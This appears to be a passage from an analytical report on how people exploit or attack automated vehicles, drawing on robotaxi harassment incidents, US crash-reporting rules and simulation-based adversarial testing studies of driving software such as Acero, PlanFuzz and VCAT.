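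In the first six scenarios, participants followed either a cautious automated car or a brisk human-driven one. For example, the automated car waited 3 seconds after a light turned green and stopped at a yellow light that the human driver went through. Aggressive and moderate drivers were much more likely to want to overtake, honk or change lanes behind the automated car, while defensive drivers showed no significant difference. This result doesn't separate the effect of automation from the effect of driving style, so people might be just as impatient with a human driver who waited 3 seconds at a green light.

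The other four scenarios are a better test because the automated and human-driven cars moved in the same way. Each recording stopped before showing what the other car would do, and participants chose, for instance, whether to turn left across its path or wait. Across all 36 participants, the type of car made no significant difference. Among the 12 who were aggressive drivers, the odds of choosing the aggressive option were 2.64 times as high when the other car was automated (p = 0.04). At that ratio, an aggressive driver who turned in front of half of the human-driven cars would turn in front of about 73 per cent of the automated ones.

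Ma and Zhang conclude that aggressive drivers are more likely to take advantage of automated vehicles, but the evidence is weak. They tested three groups separately, and three independent tests have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05 by luck. A direct test found no significant difference in how the groups responded to automation. In one of the left-turn scenarios, the oncoming car was about 200 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour, which left about 10 seconds to turn. A driver who turns in that gap may not force the other car to slow down, so the "aggressive" choice is not necessarily exploitation.

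Their paper also describes a driving-simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues, who told drivers that automated vehicles drive defensively. Under time pressure, these drivers merged into smaller gaps with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones, but without it there was no significant difference. This is consistent with assertive drivers pushing in when they have something to gain, though they may take fewer risks on a real road, where misjudging a gap could injure someone.

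### Encounters with robotaxis

These experiments leave out the danger to a robotaxi's passengers. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo robotaxi when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. Griffith reports in the New York Times that the man punched the windows, tried to open the locked doors and lift the car, and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot.

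The car did not move because the man was too close. Its software does not let passengers take over the driving, and Waymo's support staff said they would not direct it away while someone was nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders who had started cheering the man on distracted him. He moved far enough away for the car to leave, and the police arrived soon after.

This is a clear case of intent to harm because the man announced his motive, and a police report supports Fulop's account. The main danger was to the trapped passengers. The vehicle avoided hitting anyone, as its designers intended, which left the passengers within the attacker's reach. A test that counted only collisions would record the encounter as a success. SFist, a San Francisco news site, asks whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker.

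In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then left after about five minutes. The case rests on his account. He believed they were trying to rob him, so intent to harm fits here too, although the men may not have been hostile to automated cars. The danger was again that the car stayed still with a passenger trapped inside. Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that he had felt safe. He thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and he was glad that the car's cameras were recording. Fulop, by contrast, stopped using Waymo for a time.

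Carscoops' *PSA* describes a less hostile clip from September 2026, in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. He ran alongside it, went back into the street and then seems to have made two more attempts, although he stayed off the road in the last one. The Cybercab stopped every time, and a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes.

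Exploitation is the closest of the five classes, since the man counted on the car to stop and apparently didn't want to be hit. But he wasn't trying to get anywhere. He seems to have been testing whether the car would detect him, and if he hoped it would fail, his behaviour was adversarial. The Cybercab could have hit him or been hit by traffic behind it, and he also blocked the road briefly. The only evidence is a clip posted on social media, which doesn't show how much braking distance the car had left.

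Police and Waymo link one man in Denver to at least 30 attacks on the company's cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which relays reports from the New York Times and the Denver Post. According to a police report, he stopped his car in front of the Waymo cars, placed orange cones around them to block them in and threw eggs at them. He sometimes threw the eggs from his own car.

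At least one of the Denver cars had a passenger, who said he was more shocked than scared. Waymo had to withdraw each car for cleaning, at a total cost of about $2,000. The attacks fit the intent-to-harm class, though they mostly harmed property and service. The man also blocked the road with his cones. The district attorney's office initially said no crime had occurred because there was no damage.

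People have found other ways to disable or delay the cars. Griffith describes two incidents from 2024. A man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a stationary car with passengers inside, and two men stood in front of another car to harass its passenger. In July 2026, Barmann reported another case in which vandalism left a passenger helpless (*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

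### Finding these cases in fleet records

A clip shows an encounter from outside, while the vehicle's records can show when it detected the person, what it predicted and how hard it braked. A developer can use software to search those records for easily detected events, such as a hard stop or a long wait with somebody standing beside the car. An analyst can then review the video and sensor data from the preceding seconds to work out who had priority, when the other person could first have seen the car and whether they reacted to it. If the same pattern turns up at several junctions, engineers can reconstruct it as a test scenario.

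Test vehicles with a human safety driver also produce disengagement logs, which record when the automated system stops driving or the safety driver takes over. Analysts can use these logs to find moments when the system struggled or the driver lost confidence in it. But a cautious driver will often intervene before the other person has shown what they would do. If a pedestrian steps towards the road and the driver brakes immediately, nobody learns whether the pedestrian was about to cross or whether the software would have stopped.

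A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but it can request remote assistance from a person in a control centre, who looks at the situation and advises the vehicle. The time, place and reason for these requests can help identify incidents in which people blocked the car, as can passengers' calls to customer support. The San Francisco attack involved no crash but still left a record of this kind, because Waymo's support team stayed on the phone with the passengers throughout.

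Each search method has limits. A search for long stops near traffic cones would find the Denver attacks, but also many roadworks. A search for hard braking would miss a driver who regularly cuts in and makes the car slow gently. It would also miss a person the vehicle never detected, because the vehicle would not have braked in response. To find those cases, a developer would have to reprocess recordings with better perception software or look for people who passed unusually close.

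Researchers outside the companies have to rely mostly on published records. Ma and Zhang built ten scenarios from reports of 53 crashes involving automated vehicles in California between 2015 and 2017. They chose crashes that involved a human driver, required that driver to make a decision and could be reproduced in a simulator. Nine of the ten scenarios were at junctions, because 89 per cent of the reported crashes had happened there. The reports supplied road layouts and movements, but the researchers had to ask drivers in the experiment how they would choose.

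Ma and Zhang cite an analysis by Petrović and colleagues in which 64.2 per cent of crashes between automated and human-driven vehicles were rear-end collisions, compared with 28.3 per cent of crashes between human-driven vehicles. Aggressive tailgating could explain the difference, but so could inattention or an automated car that brakes where the driver behind expects it to keep going. The percentages also don't show that automated vehicles have more rear-end crashes per mile, because the rear-end share would rise if they had fewer crashes of other kinds.

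### What US crash reports capture

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A crash involving a vehicle capable of doing all the driving is reportable only if the automated system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A vehicle can count as involved without touching anything, for example if somebody alleges that its braking contributed to a crash between others.

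The company must report a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or led to a vehicle being towed away. It must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is below that amount, it must report the crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object. The examples in the table are invented.

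| What happens | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| A man jumps in front of a robotaxi, which stops without touching him. | No, because there is no impact. |
| The same robotaxi stops, and a car runs into the back of it. The other driver goes to hospital. | Yes, within five days. |
| It stops, and a driver behind swerves into a parked car, causing $3,000 of damage. He blames the robotaxi's braking. | Yes, in the monthly report. |
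| A driver cuts in and scrapes a robotaxi, causing $600 of damage and no injury. | No, because the robotaxi was struck and the damage is small. |
| A robotaxi swerves round someone who refuses to move and hits a bollard, causing $300 of damage. | Yes, in the monthly report. |
| Four people stand around a robotaxi for ten minutes and threaten the passenger, but damage nothing. | No, because there is no crash. |

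If a driver cuts in and causes $600 of damage, the crash would have appeared in the data under the previous version of the order but not under the current one, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. This matters for the study of exploitation because a minor scrape, caused by a driver misjudging how quickly a robotaxi will yield, may be the first visible sign of a habit that could later cause a serious crash.

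NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it designed the damage limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. In its experience with thousands of reports, minor collisions seldom provide useful information about defects. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, or of cases where the automated vehicle avoided an impact, because this would increase the burden on companies.

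The order gives NHTSA early warning of possible defects, and the agency can request more information when a report looks worrying. NHTSA also draws on consumer complaints and media reports. But a vehicle that stops 20 centimetres short of an uncooperative person may have the same weakness as one that crashes. Its developer can learn from the recording, while NHTSA may never hear about the incident.

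The public version of a crash report may leave out why the crash happened, because NHTSA lets companies claim that their written narrative is confidential business information. The standard fields can show that a car struck a robotaxi from behind, but a reader would usually need the narrative to learn that the robotaxi had just stopped for a man who was deliberately jumping in front of it. Companies may also fail to report crashes that the order covers. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the amended order for doing too little about underreporting.

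The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the April changes the most significant update to the state's rules since 2018. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must now report hard braking, vehicle immobilisations and miles travelled. Hard-braking data could capture an encounter like the Cybercab's, and immobilisation data might capture one like Fulop's. A count of hard stops will not identify their causes, though, so someone would still have to review the recordings to distinguish a person who jumped out deliberately from a child chasing a ball.

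### Why there is no rate per mile

News reports show that particular events happened, but not how often such events happen. Calculating a rate requires a complete count of incidents and a measure of how much the vehicles drove. NHTSA does not collect fleet mileage under its order, and the agency says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, according to Griffith. If journalists reported five cases that year in which people trapped a passenger, the rate would be one in 3 million trips. If they heard about only one case in twenty, the true rate would be one in 150,000. Waymo calls the San Francisco attack a "rare occurrence", which is compatible with either rate.

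The cases that reach the news are also a selective sample. Fulop works in technology, Sorman-Nilsson is an author and speaker, and the passenger whom two men harassed in 2024 is a technologist and writer. Such people may get a reporter's attention more easily than most. When someone blocks an empty car, there is no passenger to tell the story. Police records can miss most incidents too. In Denver, Waymo authorised its investigators to report only seven of the 30 or so incidents to the police.

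Incidents also cluster. SFist reports that people vandalised and burned Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. That month's incident rate would have been a poor guide to the next month's. In Denver, where Waymo runs just over 100 vehicles, one man's egg attacks could account for most of the local harassment rate, which would drop as soon as he stopped.

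## Searching for dangerous behaviour in simulation

Crash reports and fleet records contain only what people have already done around automated vehicles. To find other weaknesses before they appear on the road, researchers run driving software in a simulator, where an algorithm controls another road user and searches for behaviour that makes the vehicle under test fail. Researchers call this adversarial search, though a careless driver might do some of the same things by accident.

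### The search loop

A typical search has five steps:

1. Choose a scene, including the road, the weather and everyone's starting position and speed.
2. Let an algorithm control another road user, such as the car in front.
3. Run the simulation, with the driving software in control of the vehicle under test.
4. Score how close the vehicle came to breaking a safety rule.
5. Adjust the other road user's behaviour to bring the score down, and repeat from step 3.

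Suppose a rule requires the time to collision to stay above 2.5 seconds. In one run its lowest value is 3.1 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.6 seconds. The algorithm then changes the time at which the other car brakes, and the margin shrinks to 0.2 seconds. After another change the margin is −0.1 seconds, so the vehicle has broken the rule. If the score had recorded only whether there was a crash, it would have been the same for the first two runs and would not have shown that the first change brought the vehicle closer to breaking the rule.

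As an optimisation problem, the search is to choose u from U so as to

minimise ρ(F(s, u)), subject to cⱼ(F(s, u)) ≥ 0 for every constraint j

- s is the scene.
- u is the other road user's behaviour, for example a sequence of steering, throttle and brake commands.
- U is the set of behaviours that are physically possible.
- F is the simulator. It takes a scene and a behaviour, runs the driving software and returns a record of how everyone moved.
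- ρ (rho) is the margin by which the vehicle under test kept to the safety rule. It is negative if the vehicle broke the rule.
- cⱼ is the margin by which the other road user kept to constraint j, such as a speed limit.

The constraints matter because the easiest way to make ρ negative is usually to ram the vehicle, which reveals little about its software.

F includes the whole driving system, so nobody can write it as a formula and calculate which change to u would lower ρ fastest. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) explains that ρ does not vary smoothly with the inputs, which rules out the usual gradient methods. The algorithm has to try a behaviour, compute its score and then choose another.

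### Choosing what to try next

Search algorithms differ mainly in how they make that choice.

| | How it chooses | What it needs | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | It tries several small changes and keeps the best one. | A score that responds to small changes | At a behaviour that every small change makes worse, even if a very different one would succeed |
| Bayesian optimisation | It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries behaviour that the model rates as promising or uncertain. | Behaviour that a few numbers can describe | Around an early success, which it may repeat with slight variations |
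| Reinforcement learning | It trains a controller by trial and error to earn a reward, for example for causing a crash. | Many simulated encounters, and rewards often enough to learn from | Without any reward if crashes are too rare, or on one trick that it keeps repeating |

Hill climbing and Bayesian optimisation normally produce a fixed list of commands for one scene. Reinforcement learning takes longer but produces a controller that reacts to the vehicle, so a tester can reuse it from other starting positions.

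### Acero

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) built Acero, a tool that uses hill climbing to search for dangerous manoeuvres. They assumed a driver who wants to cause a crash without being in it or getting the blame. An earlier search tool, AV-Fuzzer, let the adversary break traffic laws and crash, but Acero forbids both.

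The team turned safety guidance from NHTSA into seven rules. They tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver, against two of them, and Autoware, an open-source system designed to drive by itself, against the other five. The table lists the rules and Acero's results from 1,000 tests of each.

| The vehicle must... | Software | Violations | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
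| stay in its lane | openpilot | 101 | 5 |
| keep a safe time to collision with the car ahead | openpilot | 118 | 8 |
| keep out of restricted areas, such as pavements | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
| respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 14 | 3 |
| respond to vehicles that cut in | Autoware | 57 | 4 |
| respond to oncoming vehicles in its path | Autoware | 22 | 5 |
| respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 29 | 3 |

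Song and colleagues wrote each rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. All seven have one of two forms:

always (distance to the forbidden area > 0)

always (time to collision > τ)

The threshold τ is the time the vehicle needs to stop under full braking. For the car-following rule, it also includes a person's reaction time. Depending on the rule, the score is either the distance itself or the time to collision minus τ. Acero searches for violations of one rule at a time because the adversary may need different manoeuvres to cause different violations, such as forcing a vehicle onto the pavement or making it hit the car ahead.

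The adversary must meet seven constraints. It must obey signals and signs, drive on the correct side of the road, and keep a safe distance when following and when changing lanes. It must not hit anyone, accelerate and brake at the same time, or use more than 60 per cent of full throttle, braking or steering.

At each step, Acero divides the area that the adversary could reach into a grid and picks a random point in each cell. It simulates the command that leads to each point, discards any that break a constraint and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It then concentrates on commands that would change the two cars' relative position in the same direction as that one. After each trial, Acero returns to the moment before the command by restarting the simulation and replaying the earlier commands. It can't jump back directly because the driving software keeps recent camera images in memory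 and would still have images from the trial.

The team tested each rule in two scenes, one with only the road users the rule required and the other with extra traffic and varied weather. They ran 500 tests in each of the 14 scenes. Acero found 219 successful attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware. In 250 of the 341 attacks (73.3 per cent), the vehicle under test hit another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an object, while the adversary escaped. In the other 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything.

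Many of these attacks are nearly the same, so Acero groups them by the shape of the adversary's path. This left 28 groups, 13 for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. The researchers used a different similarity threshold for each rule, and the number of groups depends partly on those thresholds.

### Why the software failed

Four of the researchers examined the driving logs to find the cause of each group. In 13 groups, something blocked the vehicle's view of an obstacle, either completely or until about a second before the crash. In one openpilot case, another car briefly hid a bend in the road. A human driver would have remembered the bend, but openpilot used only a short history of camera images and carried straight on.

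Another 10 groups involved perception errors, which here include errors in predicting where others will go. Autoware normally stopped for a stationary police car. But when the adversary passed close to the police car, the software applied its prediction for the moving car to the stationary one, so it expected the police car to turn out of the way and drove into it.

The remaining five groups, all in Autoware, came from planning. Three involved a setting that controls where the vehicle begins to slow for an obstacle. Its default value was zero, which switched the function off. When the researchers changed it to 3 and replayed an attack, the vehicle avoided the crash.

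Uncooperative drivers can therefore cause perception failures even though they and their cars look ordinary. Some violations do not depend on the adversary, however, because Autoware's tracker often missed small moving objects such as pedestrians and cyclists whatever the other car did. For that rule, commands chosen without using the score succeeded about as often as the full search.

Song and colleagues report that, across all the rules, guided search succeeded about 3.5 times as often per test as unguided search. They give a rate of 1.4 per cent for unguided search, but their count of 16 violations in 700 tests works out at 2.3 per cent. The comparison also leaves out computing time. A guided openpilot test took about 250 seconds because of the rewinding, while an unguided one took roughly 12 seconds including set-up. Unguided search could have run about 20 tests in the time one guided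 test took, so it might have found more violations per hour, though perhaps with more repeats.

The attacks were fairly fragile. When the team replayed one attack from each group in 14 kinds of weather, the attacks worked in an average of 37 per cent of conditions against openpilot and 23 per cent against Autoware. When the team altered the adversary's commands by up to 5 per cent, about a quarter of replays succeeded. Song and colleagues conclude from this that a human driver could carry out the attacks, but it also means that many of them depend on precise timing.

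The software versions tested, openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14.0, are also old. The simulated cars in CARLA had no automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the crashes. The results show what kinds of weakness a search can find, but current versions may no longer have them.

### What D4+ gained by dropping fixed patterns

Acero's adversary can combine steering, throttle and braking freely. Some other tools give the adversary a fixed pattern and search only for its best timing and strength. This makes the search easier but limits it to variations on patterns the researchers had already imagined.

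Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared the two approaches. They simulated an adversary driving on a straight motorway ahead of three cars on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance. The adversary succeeds if two of the cars behind it collide with each other and it isn't involved in the crash. In the researchers' earlier tool, D4, the adversary followed one of two patterns, which the search adjusted using three or six numbers. In D4+, the search chooses a new level of braking or acceleration every six seconds, and a smooth curve supplies the values in between. This keeps the number of choices small without fixing the pattern.

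The best fixed-pattern search found 246 crashes and the best free search found 1,840, but the free search also covered more speeds and following distances. The table compares only attacks at 20 metres per second that began once the cars had reached a steady speed. Its figures depend on the assumption that the researchers ran 100 tests at every whole metre in the ranges they give. Cross-entropy, the other search method, draws behaviours from a probability distribution and then shifts the distribution towards those that scored best.

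| | Bayesian optimisation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, persistent | 246 of 800 (31%) | 185 of 800 (23%) |
| Fixed pattern, intermittent | 178 of 800 (22%) | 169 of 800 (21%) |
| Free pattern | 664 of 1,300 (51%) | 244 of 1,300 (19%) |

Dropping the fixed patterns seems to have helped Bayesian optimisation but not cross-entropy, which the researchers say needed more than 100 tests to explore the larger search space. These percentages are not quite comparable, though, because the fixed-pattern tests included distances of 2 to 4 metres, where the car behind usually hit the adversary, while the free tests included distances above 11 metres, where attacks seldom worked.

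The free search's clearer gain was finding behaviour that the fixed patterns did not contain. It often settled on repeated changes of speed that made the line of cars oscillate. This happens because each car responds only to the one directly ahead, so it starts to correct its speed after that car has changed its own. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest that a following distance of at least 11 metres would prevent many of these crashes. They tested a simple controller of their own, so the figure may not apply to cars on sale.

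### Needless stopping

A search that scores only crashes can miss a vehicle that stops unnecessarily. A vehicle standing still in an empty lane stays in its lane, and its time to collision with anything ahead never falls, so it gets an excellent score however long it remains stopped.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for this failure with a tool called PlanFuzz. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many automatically varied inputs. PlanFuzz adds objects, vehicles and pedestrians around the vehicle under test and looks for arrangements that make the vehicle stop or give up a manoeuvre without good reason.

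To do this, the researchers first defined what counts as a good reason. A vehicle should stop for a box in its lane, but not for one beside the road. They wrote rules called planning invariants. Each rule specifies a driving situation, limits on what the surrounding objects may do, and a decision that should not change as long as the objects stay within those limits. For example, a vehicle following a lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane.

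PlanFuzz guides its search by measuring how close the values inside the planner's code are to triggering a stop. The planner's decision alone is a poor score for hill climbing because it is either go or stop. Moving an object closer to the lane doesn't change the score until the decision flips, so the search can't tell which moves are bringing the planner closer to stopping.

A flaw in Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how this works. The software keeps 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object at the roadside. With objects at both edges of a 2.7-metre lane, it calculates that 1.9 metres are left. It assumes the car is 2.11 metres wide, so it treats the empty lane as blocked and stops. As an object moves closer to the lane, the calculated width shrinks gradually, and the search can use that number as a guide long before the car's decision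 changes.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and the version of Autoware that Acero tested. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could prevent a lane change needed to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. At a stop sign, Apollo counted bicycles parked off the road as traffic that had arrived first, and waited for them to go. It could also abandon a lane change because of a car behind it that was staying in its lane. In a full simulation of one Autoware flaw, the vehicle was still waiting after about 30 minutes.

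PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw, compared with 208 seconds for a version that sampled at random. A general-purpose fuzzer found none in 24 hours. The comparison favours PlanFuzz somewhat, because the researchers started every search from situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. PlanFuzz also needs access to the source code, and a person has to write the invariants.

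Changes that prevent crashes can cause more needless stops, and vice versa. Song and colleagues suggest more conservative settings as a defence against the crashes that Acero found, but most of the flaws that PlanFuzz found come from settings that are already too conservative. A developer who widens a safety margin after searching for crashes should therefore search for needless stops as well. Other drivers could also exploit such stops to take priority reliably.

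### Training against the adversary

If a vehicle has a learned driving policy, a developer can also train it on the failures that a search finds. This is adversarial training, which *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes as a game between two players. The driving policy has adjustable parameters θ, the adversary has parameters ψ, and J is the vehicle's average reward for driving well. Training looks for

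max over θ of [min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)]

In other words, the adversary does as much damage as it can, and the vehicle learns to drive as well as possible despite that.

*VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) first keeps the vehicle's policy fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. It then fixes the adversary and trains the vehicle.

Crashes were so rare at first that an adversary trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned little. VCAT therefore adds a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One neural network, with fixed random settings, turns each situation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Its predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar situations, so the adversary earns a bonus when the prediction error is large. VCAT also estimates which situations are bad for the vehicle, but this estimate had little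 effect alone. In the first of three junction scenes, the crash rate was 21.6 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning, 22.2 per cent with the estimate added, and 83.4 per cent with both the estimate and the curiosity reward.

The team then tested whether a vehicle trained against one adversary could cope with another. The table shows those results alongside crash rates from before adversarial training. DDPG and TD3 are other reinforcement-learning methods for training an adversary, while the random adversary simply starts from random positions.

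| Vehicle trained against | Tested against | Junction without signals | Right turn at signals | Left turn at signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | VCAT | 83.4% | 23.8% | 46.0% |
| Random | VCAT | 83.6% | 23.2% | 42.9% |
| DDPG | VCAT | 91.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| No adversary | Random | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| VCAT | Random | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| VCAT | TD3 | 3.0% | 10.8% | 6.3% |

Training against random traffic gave the vehicle almost no protection from VCAT's adversary. Training against the DDPG adversary helped at the two junctions with signals but made the vehicle more likely to crash at the one without.

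The vehicle trained with VCAT crashed fairly rarely against TD3, which suggests that training against a more varied adversary protects more broadly. But it crashed no less often against random traffic than a vehicle without adversarial training. Cai and colleagues also do not report what happens if a new adversary trains against the improved vehicle. That test would be harder, and more relevant if drivers adapt to each software update. Each of the three scenes had only two cars.

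Later studies also find that training against one adversary often protects a vehicle mainly against that adversary. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), vehicles tended to avoid collisions best in scenarios from the generator used to train them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports that vehicles trained with existing methods often do well against the attacks used in training but worse against unfamiliar ones. Both papers propose training on a wider range of attacks and report that this improves performance against unfamiliar adversaries. Those results come from the developers of the methods, and the unfamiliar adversaries were still programs rather than people.

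An adversary can also be too strong. According to *From Attacks to Curricula*, unconstrained attacks can leave the policy with no useful signal to learn from, and it then becomes overly cautious. If every action leads to a crash, for instance, training doesn't indicate which action was better. The resulting vehicle may do well in crash tests but still show the excessive caution that PlanFuzz looks for.

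### Tests of newer systems

Much of this research still uses old software. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) introduces a new search tool but tests it on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, the simulator that Wan and colleagues used in 2022. Companies also have difficulty using such tools. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners called one fuzzing tool promising but said their own systems could not yet run it at scale. Many of their test scenarios are recordings of real drives, which they cannot freely change.

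End-to-end systems, which plan with one learned model, are harder to examine. A search like Acero's could still work, because it needs only the vehicle's movements. But PlanFuzz's score relies on conditions written in the planner's code, which an end-to-end model doesn't have.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) tested two end-to-end planners in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's own movements determine what it sees next. One of them, UniAD, crashed in 66.7 per cent of encounters before training on generated dangerous scenes and 65.2 per cent afterwards. Collisions with stationary objects fell from 33.1 to 23.1 per cent, but frontal collisions rose from 90.2 to 94.0 per cent and side collisions from 76.8 to 78.4 per cent.

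The same training greatly improved UniAD's planning when it did not have to drive the path it planned. The average distance between its plan and the reference path, measured three seconds ahead, fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99 metres. A developer who checked only the plans would have concluded that the training had largely worked, but copying good responses to dangerous scenes had not taught UniAD to drive through them.

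*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result, although its collision data did not come from an adversarial search. Further training on that data alone slightly worsened the overall performance of TF++, an end-to-end driving system. Performance improved by 14 per cent when the researchers also gave the system a separate estimate of collision risk. These are research systems, so the results do not show how a commercial robotaxi would perform, but they suggest that finding failures is easier than using them to improve a driving system.

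### What a failure count means

One failure proves that the software can break a safety rule in the simulator. If the developers can replay it, they can look for the cause, as Acero's researchers did with Autoware's zero setting. The number of failures is much less informative.

Acero's 7,000 tests produced 341 violations, or 4.9 per cent. This is not a crash rate, because the researchers put an adversary beside the vehicle in every test to search for a way to cause harm. The count also depends on how they constrained the adversary. When they removed the constraints and ran 100 tests each of the car-following and cut-in rules, the adversary crashed into the vehicle 24 and 27 times respectively. Cui, Fang and colleagues' *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that can test real cars against a mix of real and simulated traffic. Its algorithm makes other vehicles more aggressive whenever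 the car performs well, so a better car faces harder tests and could fail as often as a worse one.

Counting distinct groups of failures is better than counting every failure, since one flaw can produce hundreds of failures. But fixing the largest group first may be a mistake, because a search can find the same harmless lane departure many times and a fatal flaw only once.

A fair comparison between driving systems requires the same rules, scenes and amount of searching for each. Acero found more violations in openpilot than in Autoware, but it tested them against different rules. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested three driving policies with the same adversarial generator. Two policies each failed in 51.43 per cent of cases but had different kinds of collision. The third failed half as often but was still vulnerable to aggressive behaviour at high speed, where crashes do more damage.

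A count of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers could explain why Acero never got Autoware to enter a restricted area. Autoware fixes its route before it sets off and changes it only if it gets a new destination. Without such an explanation, a count of zero may mean only that the search was too short or got stuck.

To estimate risk, researchers need to know how likely each behaviour is on real roads. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes two methods that take this into account. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures while keeping the behaviour probable under a model of normal conditions. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

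estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of Iᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the other road user's behaviour in run i. Iᵢ is 1 if the vehicle failed and 0 if it did not. The probability of the behaviour is p on the road and q in the simulation. Hill climbing does not draw behaviours from a known distribution, so Acero's violations have no q and cannot be converted into a rate this way.

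Suppose a driver cuts in sharply in one of every 100,000 merges on the road, and a simulation makes this happen in half of its 10,000 merges. The vehicle fails in 200 of those 5,000 cut-ins and in no other merge. The raw failure rate is 2 per cent, but each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated rate is one failure in 2.5 million merges. If drivers learn that the vehicle gives way and start cutting in ten times as often, the estimate rises to one in 250,000, even though the software and the number of simulated failures are unchanged.

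## Whether a real person would behave that way

An unconstrained search tends to make pedestrians run into the vehicle, just as it tends to make drivers ram it. Hardly any real pedestrian would do that.

### Pedestrians trained to collide

In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated pedestrian to collide with a car. The pedestrian walks at a constant 2 metres per second and starts beside the road, 40 to 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 7 metres per second. The algorithm chooses the pedestrian's direction every 0.05 seconds. It receives a small reward when the pedestrian gets closer to the car and a large one when they collide. The collision reward grows with the change in the pedestrian's momentum.

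The trained pedestrian stays on the pavement until the car is close, then steps out and turns to walk straight at it. The collision changed the pedestrian's momentum by an average of 474 kilogram metres per second, compared with 286 for a pedestrian whose reward did not depend on the force of the collision.

The car in this simulation cannot steer, and it brakes only when the pedestrian is in the road and less than 10 metres away. The paper gives its braking as 2.5 metres per second squared in one place and 3.5 in another, so it needs either 9.8 or 7 metres to stop. Even at the higher braking figure, it cannot stop in time for anyone who steps out less than 7 metres ahead, which can be calculated without training an adversary. The pedestrian's final turn makes the injury worse but shows nothing more about how the car makes decisions.

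Chen and colleagues were looking for severe failures, and their result indicates how hard this car could hit someone. But it gives a developer little to fix, because a car could avoid hitting such a pedestrian hard only by driving very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

### What plausibility means

Plausibility is how likely a real person is to behave as the simulated one does. It depends on the situation and the person's motive, so we can write it as p(b | s, m), the probability of behaviour b in situation s for someone with motive m. The examples in the table are invented.

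| Behaviour | Physically possible? | Lawful? | Common? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian goes from standing still to 15 metres per second in one step. | No | Does not arise | No | No |
| A pedestrian with priority turns back halfway across a zebra crossing and starts again, five times. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A driver looks at his phone and drifts over the lane line. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
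| A teenager jumps in front of a robotaxi to make it stop, then jumps back. | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes, if he finds it funny |

Acero's adversary had to obey traffic laws, for example, but that did not make its manoeuvres plausible.

Frequency is the easiest of these to confuse with plausibility. How often people do something in a given situation also depends on how many of them have a reason to:

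p(b | s) = sum over m of p(m | s) × p(b | s, m)

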